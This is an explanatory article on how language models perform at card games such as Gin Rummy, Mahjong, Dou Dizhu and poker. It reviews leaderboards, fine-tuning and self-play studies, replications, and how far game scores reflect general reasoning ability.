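Knowing the hidden cards can still help a player who is able to use them. Kelidari and colleagues tested a search program that plays out many possible continuations before each move. With 120 continuations per move, it beat the rule-based program in 26% of games when it had to guess the hidden cards and 85% when it could see them. This gap overstates the value of knowing the cards, because seeing them also removes an error in how this kind of search handles uncertainty. When the researchers showed one of their learning programs the opponent's hand throughout training,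 it won 24.7% of games, compared with 25.5% when it was trained without seeing the hand. A model's win rate in Gin Rummy is therefore weak evidence of whether it tracks its opponent's cards.

The same researchers briefly used language models as opponents. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.2% of the models' moves were legal, compared with 79.3% when the prompt was terse. At about 26 moves a game, more than a third of games would include an illegal move even at the better rate. One of the language models beat the self-play program by three games to two, but five games are too few to show which is the stronger player.

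#### GameLab's results

More recent models have played Gin Rummy on GameLab, a site owned by the online games company Arkadium. According to Arkadium (2026), GameLab sells gameplay data, evaluations and training environments to AI developers, so the company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that its data might fix.

GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* describes a test in which five models played each other, and each pair replayed the same deals with the seats swapped. A game lasted until one player reached 100 points, which usually took several hands. GameLab's *Leaderboards* gives results for the top three models, each over 80 games. The last three columns divide up the hands each model won.

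| Model | Games won | By gin | By knocking | By undercut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 9.6% | 86.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 44.2% | 53.0% | 2.8% |

Claude's lead over Gemini is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real, while Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 could be luck.

All three win rates are above 50% because the other two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, were much weaker. If every pair played 20 games, the top three won 172 of the 200 games. DeepSeek and Grok won the other 28, 20 of them against each other, so the top three won 112 of their 120 games against those two. On the same assumption, Claude won between 29 and 37 of its 40 games against Gemini and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 won 8 to 16 of its 40 against Claude and Gemini. GameLab's sample settings use a version of Grok without reasoning, which may help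 explain the weak results at the bottom of the table.

GPT-5.2 waited for gin much more often than the other two and did worst. This fits Kelidari and colleagues' result, but their experiment is better evidence because it changed only the knocking rule. Claude and GPT-5.2 probably differ in many other ways, such as how well they choose discards.

The prompt limited how much the models could infer about each other's hands. It gave the player's deadwood count and, in the sample settings, only the last three discards, a limit GameLab chose to imitate human memory, so a model could not keep track of every discarded card. Even with the rules in the prompt, every model tried at least once to make the illegal move of discarding a card it had just taken from the discard pile. The harness allowed up to three attempts per turn, so a model that made this mistake did not necessarily lose the game.

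In June 2026, Arkadium published a newer table.

| Player | Games won | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Human baseline* | 79.9% | 1843 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8% | 1702 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 72.1% | 1695 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55.3% | 1576 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.0% | 1481 |
| DeepSeek 4 | 0.2% | 704 |

Claude dropped from first to fourth, even though the table lists a newer version of it. The announcement doesn't give the number of games, and the harness may also have changed. GameLab's *Gin Rummy* describes a prompt that includes the history of draws and discards, whereas the earlier settings included only the last three discards.

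DeepSeek won almost no games, which suggests nearly random play or repeated failures to give a usable move. Its losses also raised the other models' win rates. Excluding games against DeepSeek, and if all pairs played equally often, GPT-5.5 won about 65% of its games against the other three models, and Claude won only about 25%.

Arkadium calls the human baseline an average but does not explain how it was measured. If the human players had joined the same pool and played as many games as each model, the six win rates would have to average 50%, but they average 54%. The ratings imply that an average human would beat GPT-5.5 in 69% of games, but it's hard to say how far to trust that figure without knowing who played whom.

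### Mahjong: whether to discard a dangerous tile

Suppose one player has declared riichi, which means they need only one more tile to win. A second player is also one tile from winning, but can stay there only by discarding a seven of bamboo, which might be the tile the riichi player needs. The second player could instead break up their hand by discarding a tile that the riichi player has already discarded. That tile is safe against the riichi player, because players can't win on someone else's discard if they have already discarded any of their own winning tiles.

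The same rule makes a seven of bamboo safer to discard if the riichi player has already discarded a four of bamboo. A player holding a five and a six can win with a four or a seven, but having discarded the four, the riichi player cannot use this combination to win on another player's seven. They could still win on it with, for example, a six and an eight, so the seven is less safe than a tile they have already discarded.

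The player must weigh this risk against the value of their own hand. Suppose the seven loses 8,000 points 8% of the time. If it gets through, the player goes on to win with a probability of 40% and loses an average of 1,000 points to later risks. For a hand worth *V* points,

expected result of discarding the seven = −0.08 × 8,000 + 0.92 × (0.4 × *V* − 1,000)

Discarding the seven gains an average of 280 points if the hand is worth 5,000 and loses an average of 824 if it is worth 2,000. Playing safe can also lose points, because the riichi player may draw the winning tile and collect points from everyone. If playing safe loses an average of 600 points, the player should discard the seven with the 5,000-point hand and play safe with the 2,000-point hand.

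The match score can also change whether a player should attack. Wang and colleagues reward only the final placement. In the last hand, a player who is fourth and 1,500 points behind third can attack even with the low-scoring hand, because losing another 8,000 points would still leave them fourth. On nearly every turn, a Mahjong player must therefore combine estimates of how close the hand is to winning, how much it is worth, how dangerous each tile is and how the match score should affect the decision. Wang and colleagues' prompt supplies only the first of these estimates.

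Good players can reasonably disagree about these choices. Xu compared Mortal's choices with those of human experts at the top tables of the online platform Tenhou. The experts chose Mortal's preferred action in 81% of 153,244 decisions and one of its top two in 95%. A test that accepts only one discard will therefore mark some expert play as wrong.

#### Scores close to random play

Wang and colleagues' Mahjong reward is 3 for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, so

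average placement = 4 − average reward

GPT-4o had the best zero-shot reward, 0.25, which means an average placement of 3.75. In Xu's test, a player that chose random legal moves averaged 3.90 over 100 games against three copies of Mortal, finishing second once, third 8 times and last 91 times. A random player can avoid last place because one of the others may lose more points.

Five of the nine models in the table placed worse than 3.90, one placed exactly there, and GPT-4o was only 0.15 better. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues used a different version of Mortal. The number of games is also uncertain. They report 50 games per model, but the average reward over 50 games can't be exactly 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. Those values and the rest of the six larger models' scores fit 20 games, while the three small models' scores fit 50.

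Given the spread of results Xu found for random play, the standard error over 20 games is about 0.07. GPT-4o's lead over the random player is about two standard errors, and the best of nine random players could easily do that well by luck. GLM-4-plus finished last in every game, which would happen to a random player in about 15% of sets of 20 games. The results therefore don't show that any of the nine models played Mahjong better or worse than chance. Some of the moves may have been random, since Wang and colleagues' code replaces unusable replies with random legal actions.

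The models may still have known something about the game, because Mortal is so strong that a model could choose sensible discards most of the time and still finish last in nearly every match. Random opponents, on the other hand, would be too weak to test skill well. In RLCard's simplified Mahjong, Zha and colleagues saw only about one winning hand in 500 games of random play, so a model could beat random players by completing an occasional hand, even if it discarded carelessly.

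Opponents of intermediate strength are more useful than Mortal, because a last-place finish against Mortal gives almost no information about a model's play. On BotzoneBench's Mahjong ladder, the five largest models stopped at three different levels.

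## What models learn from being trained on card games

Wang and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Mahjong. Before any training on the game, the models did about as badly as a player choosing random legal moves. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task), they finished in an average place between 2.56 and 2.67 against three copies of Mortal. A player exactly as strong as Mortal would average 2.5. These models learned by copying a stronger player, but models can also learn a game by playing against themselves.

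### Copying a teacher

For Dou Dizhu and Guandan, Wang and colleagues trained the models to copy moves by two specialised programs, DouZero and DanZero, in games against rule-based programs. The Mahjong moves came from expert human matches played on Tenhou in 2020. For UNO and Gin Rummy, they used moves by RLCard's rule-based players, and for the three poker games, moves by DQN programs they had trained themselves. In all five of these games, the programs played against opponents that chose moves at random.

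The researchers kept only the winning side's moves where the player had a choice. They sampled a million examples each for Dou Dizhu, Guandan and Mahjong, and 400,000 for each of the other games. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and GLM4-9B, and for Dou Dizhu they also compared five Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models for one pass through the data using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

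Training Qwen2.5-7B on Dou Dizhu took 11 hours on eight H800 chips. This method required games from DouZero, which had taken 30 days to train on four much older chips, so the total training time includes both runs.

A second set of models learned all eight games from one mixture of 3.1 million examples. The table gives the range across the three main models.

| Game and measure | Before training | Trained on this game | Trained on all eight | Examples, one game / all eight |
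|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou Dizhu, games won | 9–16% | 72–82% | 85–88% | 1,000k / 700k |
| Guandan, rounds won | 0% | 60–64% | 63–70% | 1,000k / 950k |
| Mahjong, average placement | 3.92–3.96 | 2.56–2.67 | 2.62–2.92 | 1,000k / 650k |
| UNO, games won | 50–56% | 58–61% | 55–63% | 400k / 200k |
| Gin Rummy, average payoff | −0.53 to −0.36 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.18–0.19 | 400k / 50k |
| Leduc, winnings per hand | 0.52–0.63 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 400k / 250k |
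| Limit hold'em, winnings per hand | −0.04 to 1.05 | 2.84–3.02 | 2.66–2.89 | 400k / 200k |
| No-limit hold'em, winnings per hand | −2.10 to 1.25 | 4.92–7.75 | 4.86–6.02 | 400k / 100k |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can master complex card games if they have enough good data. The models clearly learned a lot, but "master" is too strong for most of these results. Mahjong is the only game in which the models faced a strong program, Mortal. They played against rule-based programs in Dou Dizhu and Guandan, and against random opponents in the other five games. The standard error of the Mahjong placements is about 0.16, so the models may have played as well as Mortal or noticeably worse.

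The researchers also conclude that Dou Dizhu and Guandan help each other but conflict with the other six games. There is decent evidence that the two help each other. All three models won more games of Dou Dizhu after mixed training, despite training on fewer examples of it, and even the smallest gain, 4.6 percentage points over 1,000 games, is about 2.7 standard errors. The conflict is less certain. Across the other six games and three models, 12 of the 18 scores fell, three rose and the three Leduc scores stayed the same. But mixed training also used fewer examples of every game, only an eighth as many for Gin Rummy, so some of the decline may come from the smaller amount of training data.

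### The weak farmers

Among the Qwen models trained only on Dou Dizhu, performance improved with size up to 7 billion parameters, but the 14-billion model came last. It won 85.8% of its games as the landlord but only 57.0% as a farmer, while the 7-billion model won 82.8% and 78.4%. GLM4-9B was also much weaker as a farmer.

Wang and colleagues suspect that filtering for winners' moves lets some bad play into their training data. When the farmers win, the filter keeps both farmers' moves, even if one played badly and the win was mostly due to the other.

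That could lower the quality of the farmer examples, but it doesn't explain why the 14-billion-parameter model learned so much less from them than the 7-billion-parameter model did. If DouZero was choosing the moves for both farmers, neither should have played badly often. The mixed training data went through the same filter, yet with that data GLM4-9B's overall win rate in Dou Dizhu rose from 72.3% to 88.2%, and larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones. The cause could also be a training run that happened to go badly. Training the 14-billion-parameter model again, with and without the filter, would help identify the cause.

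### From one game to another

Wang and colleagues also took each model trained on a single game and tested it on the other seven. The table shows some of the results, in the order Qwen, Llama, GLM.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Limit hold'em | 1.05, −0.04, 0.85 | 2.56, 2.47, 2.41 |
| Leduc | No-limit hold'em | 1.25, −2.10, −0.44 | 7.58, 6.98, 6.02 |
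| Limit hold'em | Leduc | 0.63, 0.62, 0.52 | 1.18, 1.11, 1.23 |
| Guandan | Dou Dizhu | 9%, 16%, 13% | 29%, 46%, 45% |
| Dou Dizhu | Guandan | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
| Mahjong | Dou Dizhu | 9%, 16%, 13% | 2%, 14%, 6% |
| UNO | Gin Rummy | −0.53, −0.46, −0.36 | 0.03, −0.06, −0.30 |

Training on one poker game greatly improves results at the others. After training on Leduc, which has six cards, Llama won more per hand at no-limit hold'em (6.98) than it did after training on no-limit hold'em itself (4.92). All three poker tests use random opponents, who often fold, so a habit of raising wins money in every version. This seems a more plausible explanation than Leduc having taught Llama more about no-limit hold'em than the full game did. The DQN teachers had probably learned to raise often, as Zha and colleagues' DQN player did, and the transfer may consist largely of that habit.

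Training on Guandan roughly tripled the win rate in Dou Dizhu, which has similar combinations of cards. Training on Dou Dizhu had no measurable effect on the Guandan win rate. However, even GPT-4o won only 1.9% of Guandan rounds, so a modest improvement might not show up.

Most other pairs of games showed little transfer, and some scores fell. UNO and Gin Rummy are a partial exception, at least for Qwen and Llama. Both games reward finishing quickly, and a Gin Rummy player can avoid a large loss just by choosing "knock" when it appears in the list, so the models may have learned only these simple strategies.

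#### Identical scores in Leduc

Twelve models scored exactly 0.637 in Leduc hold'em, possibly by always checking or calling, and all 12 had been trained on games other than poker. Five of them also tied at 1.14 in limit hold'em. These five came from three model families and had been trained on either UNO or Dou Dizhu. Five identical averages over 1,000 hands would be very unlikely if the models had been responding to their cards.

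The three models trained on Leduc alone also had identical scores, but higher ones. Each scored exactly 1.244, as did the three models trained on all eight games together. Leduc has so few different situations that 400,000 examples show the teacher's choice in each one many times. The teacher is a DQN program, which always picks the action it rates highest, so a student can copy it perfectly, and six perfect copies would get the same score on the same deals.

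If so, further training on the teacher's moves cannot raise the score above 1.244. There may be little more to win from a random opponent anyway, since always raising earns nearly as much. These are inferences from the scores, and checking them would require the models' actions in each hand.

### Losses outside the games

Wang and colleagues tested two of the models trained on all eight games on ordinary tasks before and after that training. Performance fell, so they trained the models further to try to recover it, using 60,000 examples split equally between general knowledge, mathematics and coding, plus 8,000 from the games. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

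| Test | Llama: before | After games | After repair | GLM: before | After games | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
| MATH-500 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 70.7 | 61.0 | 65.2 | 76.2 | 39.6 | 68.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.3 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.7 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |

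The repair restored Llama's mathematics score and most of GLM's coding score on HumanEval. But it barely changed Llama's knowledge score, lowered GLM's further, and made both models worse at following instructions. The researchers attribute the last result to the lack of instruction-following examples in the repair data. A similar lack can't explain why Llama's score on LiveCodeBench also fell, because the data included 20,000 coding examples. Performance in the games stayed about the same.

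One likely cause of the original losses is that the training examples contained only the move. A model trained on millions of answers without working may stop reasoning before it answers. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by training models on games played by a larger model, with and without its written reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and logic rose from 45.5% to 62.5% when the reasoning was included and fell to 28.8% when only the moves were. The other three models lost 35 to 40 points when the reasoning was missing.

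The training method may matter too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models that learned mathematics in different ways. It reports that gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, carried over to other subjects much better than gains from copying examples. Copying examples often made models lose other skills.

### Text or a grid: the Mahjong replication

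Xu's October 2026 replication of the Mahjong experiment took about five days of computing on a single consumer graphics card. Xu trained most of the language models on 100,000 decisions from top-level Tenhou matches and gave all of them the original experiment's prompt, which contains 36 fields of information.

Xu also trained a *board encoder*, a small network that takes the position as numbers instead of text. It receives 58 numbers for each of the 34 kinds of tile and 71 more for the position as a whole, all calculated from the same 36 fields. It then picks a legal action from a set of 46. The first version had 2.6 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than the language models.

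The table shows how often each player chose Mortal's preferred action in 5,000 test decisions and how it placed on average against three copies of Mortal. The labels "Human" and "Mortal" show whose choices the model learned to copy.

| Player | Training decisions | Agreement with Mortal | Average placement | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random legal moves* | – | – | 3.90 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, human | 100,000 | 74.3% | 3.03 | 100 |
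| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Mortal | 100,000 | 76.8% | 3.11 | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, human | 100,000 | 75.8% | 3.01 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Mortal | 100,000 | 77.8% | 2.95 | 100 |
| Small encoder, Mortal | 100,000 | 80.6% | 2.85 | 1,000 |
| Larger encoder, Mortal | 1,710,000 | 94.7% | 2.51 | 1,000 |

Trained on the same 100,000 decisions with the same target answers, the small encoder agreed with Mortal 80.6% of the time and the best language model 77.8%. The test covered 5,000 decisions, so the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of positions. Training took 1.6 minutes for the encoder and 13.1 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model. Xu concludes that text is the bottleneck.

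The gap did not show up clearly in play. On the same deals, the small encoder finished only 0.05 and 0.03 places better than the two 0.8-billion-parameter models, and neither difference was statistically significant. Copying Mortal instead of humans raised the 2-billion-parameter model's agreement with Mortal by two points, but its placement on identical deals improved by only 0.06, with an error of 0.13. Copying Mortal seemed to change the smaller model's style, as that version claimed 3.3 discards a match, compared with 2.2 for the version that copied humans, and won more hands.

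The agreement figures don't isolate the effect of using text instead of grids. The encoder could go through its data up to 16 times and adjust all its weights, while the language models went through it once and adjusted only the weights LoRA adds. The language models had to write out a move, while the encoder chose from a fixed list. Xu points out these differences and limits the claim to this kind of brief training. Each model also had only one training run, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

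#### Reaching parity with Mortal

The larger encoder has 4.9 million parameters and was trained on 1.71 million decisions. For each decision, the training data included Mortal's preferred action and its ratings of all the possible actions. The ratings show which other moves were nearly as good. Without the ratings, agreement was 91.6% instead of 94.7%, so most of the improvement over the small encoder came from other changes, such as the additional data.

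The encoder's average placement was 2.51, with a standard error of 0.03. Xu ran a test designed to show that two players are equal to within 0.10 places, and it gave strongly significant evidence that they were (*p* = 0.0006). On identical deals, the encoder also beat the two 0.8-billion-parameter language models by about 0.45 places, but it had 17 times as much training data, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of using text.

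Parity is also about the best that copying can achieve here. A perfect copy of Mortal playing three Mortals would have an average placement of exactly 2.5, however well Mortal plays. To check that the encoder's skill wasn't limited to games against Mortal, Xu had it play three of the small encoders, and its average placement was 2.26.

The original models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 2.56 to 2.67, fall between this encoder and Xu's language models. They played against a different version of Mortal, and they were larger and had more data than Xu's. It is not known whether text is still a handicap for models of that size, or for the far larger ones now in use.

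Xu also fed an encoder's output into the 0.8-billion-parameter language model. The encoder alone agreed with Mortal 92.2% of the time and the combination 91.6%, so the language model had learned to pass on the encoder's choice without improving it. The language model was more useful for writing explanations. When a program supplied facts such as how many tiles would help the hand, 93% of the model's sentences matched the correct text exactly, compared with 43% without those facts. Because the explanations followed a template, these figures measure how accurately the model copied facts rather than its judgment.

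#### The filter in the code

While replicating the work, Xu also found that the original paper doesn't match its code. Wang and colleagues reported keeping only the game winner's moves, but their Mahjong code keeps the moves of whoever has the most points at the end of each hand.

Suppose a player who is far behind wins a hand but remains in second place. The code drops that player's moves and keeps those of the leader, who may have spent the hand discarding safe tiles. The training data therefore contains many examples of protecting a lead and fewer of catching up. Xu followed the code so that the results would be comparable, and nobody has yet trained a model without the filter to measure its effect.

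### Self-play on Kuhn poker

A teacher's moves limit how good a student can become. Self-play avoids this limit, and researchers hope it will also teach reasoning that is useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training made the model more likely to repeat reasoning and moves that led to better results. The model saw no mathematics problems during training.

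One seat often has an advantage, so they compared each result with the average for that seat:

learning signal = result − average result for this seat in this game

If the first player has been averaging −0.1, subtracting that average makes a win count as 1.1 and a loss as −0.9. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its scores on other tests fell.

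After self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base's average over eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training only on Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the section on bluffing, produced nearly all of the gain, raising the average to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases carried over from the games to the tests. GPT-4.1 classified the trained model's reasoning and found that it worked through cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, the habit most closely tied to poker, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

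The study compared self-play with two alternatives. Training the model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%. Playing against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the model then learned to beat that opponent and stopped improving.

The size of the gain depends on the starting model. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or answer questions in a chat, gained more than two models that had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 1.4. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, which almost any reasoning task could teach. Two of the eight starting scores for the Qwen base models came from a different test procedure, with worked examples in the prompt, so the gains calculated from them are less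 reliable.

### Re-runs and controls

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Stratagem*, using the original code and the same 4-billion-parameter model. The average over the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original experiment. Half of the gain came from Minerva Math, where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. The score stayed at 10% on the AIME 2024 competition and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC 2023.

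This is a partial replication. The competition tests are short (AIME has 30 problems), so a few answers can change a score a lot. The researchers also used the result as a baseline for their own method, in which GPT-4 rewards reasoning that is abstract and builds on earlier steps. Their method gained about 10 points, but it trained the model on GPT-4's judgments as well as on the games.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train Qwen3-4B, which already reasons before it answers, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Skills carried over to similar games. Against an equilibrium player in Leduc poker, a model trained only on Kuhn poker scored 63 on the paper's scale, averaged over both seats, compared with 43 for one trained on noughts and crosses and 46 for one trained on Hanabi.

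Transfer to other reasoning was weaker. When the model worked alone, training on all three games raised its average over seven tests from 60.7% to 62.8%. Most of that gain came from AQUA, a test of algebra word problems, where its score rose 12 points. The other six scores rose by an average of 0.4 points, and the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. Before training, the model scored 39.8% on AQUA when it worked alone but 80.7% when several copies debated the answer, which suggests that some of its failures alone had more to do with how it gave its answers than with algebra. Yuan and colleagues emphasize such group settings, where their model's average rose by 3.0 to 3.5 points.

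Another model, trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert, still played that game fairly well but scored exactly zero on all five other games, including Leduc. These uniform zeros look more like a failure to produce usable moves than bad strategy.

GameSmith provides the most useful control. Li and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for several kinds of task, then trained smaller models on equal amounts of each. The tasks were SPIRAL's three games, 29 families of games (those three and 26 invented by a language model), and ordinary logic and math problems. The table gives average scores over 13 tests. The last column shows the model from the previous column after it went on to play against itself.

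| Model | Before training | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | 29 game families | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on reasoning about three small games helped almost exactly as much as training it on reasoning about ordinary problems. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning how the larger model reasons, whatever the subject. Self-play then added 0.3 to 2.8 points, or 0.2 to 1.9 when the models used only SPIRAL's games and method. Training on the three games didn't help Mistral-Nemo at all, while training on ordinary problems raised its average by more than ten points.

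A greater variety of games helped all four models. Some of the invented betting and trading games require more arithmetic than the original three, and Li and colleagues think this is why they helped Qwen3-4B-Base most in mathematics.

Models can also learn reasoning that helps on other tasks without training on card games or facing an opponent. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles solved 36% of the problems on OlymMATH-Hard, a difficult mathematics test, at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16% before training. In *GlyphBench* (2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks drawn from puzzles, arcade games and similar environments. It scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, and beat versions trained on mathematics or code.

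## What a game score says about general capability

A high poker score shows that a model reasons well about strategy only if the score reflects the model's play rather than luck or weak opponents. The model, not the harness, must also have done the reasoning, and it must have worked out its moves rather than recalled advice. The same ability must also show up in other tasks. A benchmark can meet some of these conditions but not others.

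### The case for games

Google launched Game Arena partly because it is hard to tell whether a model works out the answers on a conventional test or remembers them from its training data. Such tests also stop separating good models from better ones as scores approach 100%. Tests in which people judge the answers avoid these problems but depend on the judges' taste. A game has a definite winner and gets harder as the opponents improve. Kelly adds that decisions outside games rarely come with perfect information, which is why the platform added poker and Werewolf. GameLab's *AI Model Leaderboard* makes the boldest claim, that a model has to reason from first principles because every game unfolds differently and it cannot memorise the answers.

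Clear outcomes are an advantage, although card games take many hands before the winner is likely to be the better player. The argument about memorisation is weaker, because a new deal stops a model from recalling the right move for that position but not from using advice that applies to every deal, such as raising with a pair of aces or knocking early in Gin Rummy. Vals AI makes the more modest claim that its poker test complements other benchmarks and does not replace testing models on professional work.

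### Why the rankings disagree

If these tests all measured one general ability, they should rank the same models in a similar order. Four of the tests included GPT-5.2.

| Test | Opponents | First place | GPT-5.2's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, hold'em | Nine other models at one table | GPT-5.2 | 1st of 17 |
| Game Arena, hold'em (early 2026) | One other model | GPT-5.2 | 1st of 10 |
| BotzoneBench, hold'em | One conventional program | Gemini 3 Pro | 5th of 8 |
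| GameLab, Gin Rummy | One other model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3rd of 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are just as uneven. It passed every level in BotzoneBench but came eighth of ten on Game Arena.

Sample size alone may explain GPT-5.2's low place in BotzoneBench. It won 30 matches and lost 32 at Level 1, and winning one of those it lost would have moved it up. Li and colleagues attribute its place to a gambling style, because it bet all its chips more often than the other large models and folded least, but the percentages in their table of actions add up to more than 100 for every model. Vals AI's ranking is noisy too. GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below the older GPT-5, and a model that finished first with one seating plan went out early with another.

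*Settings* could matter as much. In Vals AI's test, GPT-5.2 cost ten times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and took 20 times as long, so it probably reasoned at length. In GameLab's test, it was the cheapest of the top three models, averaging 4.6 cents compared with Claude's 17.4. GameLab left most settings at their defaults, as did Li and colleagues. GPT-5.4 lost about three times as much to GTO Wizard's solver without reasoning as with it, so a lower reasoning setting could move a leading model to the middle of the rankings.

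The prompts also differ. In GameLab, the model must reply in JSON with no explanation. In BotzoneBench, it must briefly evaluate a few moves, and Vals AI's prompt includes earlier hands. Claude's win at Gin Rummy does not contradict GPT-5.2's win at hold'em, because the games are different.

A model can reason correctly and still score badly because of how its opponents play. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with a jack, a queen and a king in which everyone knows who holds the queen. A player who bets against the queen must therefore have the jack or the king. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, which is to bet the king and to bluff with the jack nine times in 13. Llama 3.3 called every time it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra came first across the paper's 50 games, but in this one it did 0.95 chips worse than the average model.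 The same bluffs would have lost fewer chips, or even won some, against opponents that sometimes folded the queen.

### What the harness contributes

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six video games: Super Mario Bros, Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, 2048 and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported that, excluding text-only models, 40% of runs without a harness failed to beat random play. With a harness that described the screen in words and kept a record of earlier moves, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

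Much of that improvement came from fixing the models' poor vision, which is not a problem in card games that already come as text. But a card-game harness can also provide strategic help. The written guidance that Li, Wang and Huang added to poker prompts cut three models' losses to the solver by 49% to 61%. Such help can change how the models rank even if they all get it. For example, a harness that counts the unseen cards removes the advantage of a model that counts well.

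The wording of a prompt can affect a model's game score even when the information in it stays the same. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports that switching between carefully written prompts could change a model's performance by more than one standard deviation. A benchmark that uses only one prompt cannot show how much of the gap between two models is due to the prompt suiting one of them better.

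### Recall and reasoning

Memorisation can raise a game score. Ace Attorney has a fixed script, and fans have posted transcripts online. Hu and colleagues found that models whose output resembled those transcripts did better. The correlation disappeared after they changed the names, reworded the background and prompted the models to reason. Card games have no script, so the concern there is that models have memorised strategy.

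One way to test for this is to disguise a familiar game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes versions of noughts and crosses that removed the name and changed the markers, or rewrote the game as a magic-square puzzle. Each model played 100 games of each version, and the results barely changed. The paper presents this as evidence of reasoning during the game. But the models often named the original game in their reasoning, so they may have recognised it and used what they already knew about it.

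Another way is to invent a game, as Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) did in *Cards Against Contamination*, which uses a trading-card game with public rules and 30 secret cards. To see how much exposure helps, they trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. They did not report results for a model trained on the ordinary examples alone, so the effect of the game data can't be isolated. The result suggests that a little practice at a game helps, but it doesn't show how much of a large model's poker score comes from advice it has read.

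Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that generates new betting games with hidden cards, for which no strategy guides exist. The program chooses the deck, the size of the hands, the rounds of betting, and extras such as auctions or chances to peek at an opponent's card. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand, and each king subtracts three.

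Twelve models played over 40,000 single deals across 50 very different games, swapping seats each time. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, too close together to rank. Llama 3.3 was far behind all the others. The researchers then measured how well this ranking predicted results elsewhere, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

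| New games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten more games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other kinds, taken one at a time | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games combined | 0.95 |

The last six were three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a market and a contract negotiation.

The results are good evidence that memorised poker strategy does not explain the ranking. The strong models' lead was larger in games less like Kuhn and Leduc poker, whereas it should have been largest in the games most like them if the models had won by recognising poker. After the researchers controlled for complexity, similarity to poker made no difference to the lead.

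General advice may still help in a new game. More than half of the weakest models' deficit against the top six came from deals in which they held weak hands, and the mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with one. A model could have learned to fold weak hands from any poker book. Shadarevian and colleagues include the use of such general knowledge in what they want to measure, which seems reasonable, since human players rely on it too. But this means that a model may score low in a new game because it failed to apply a simple rule, or score high without working out anything original.

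### Correlation with other benchmarks

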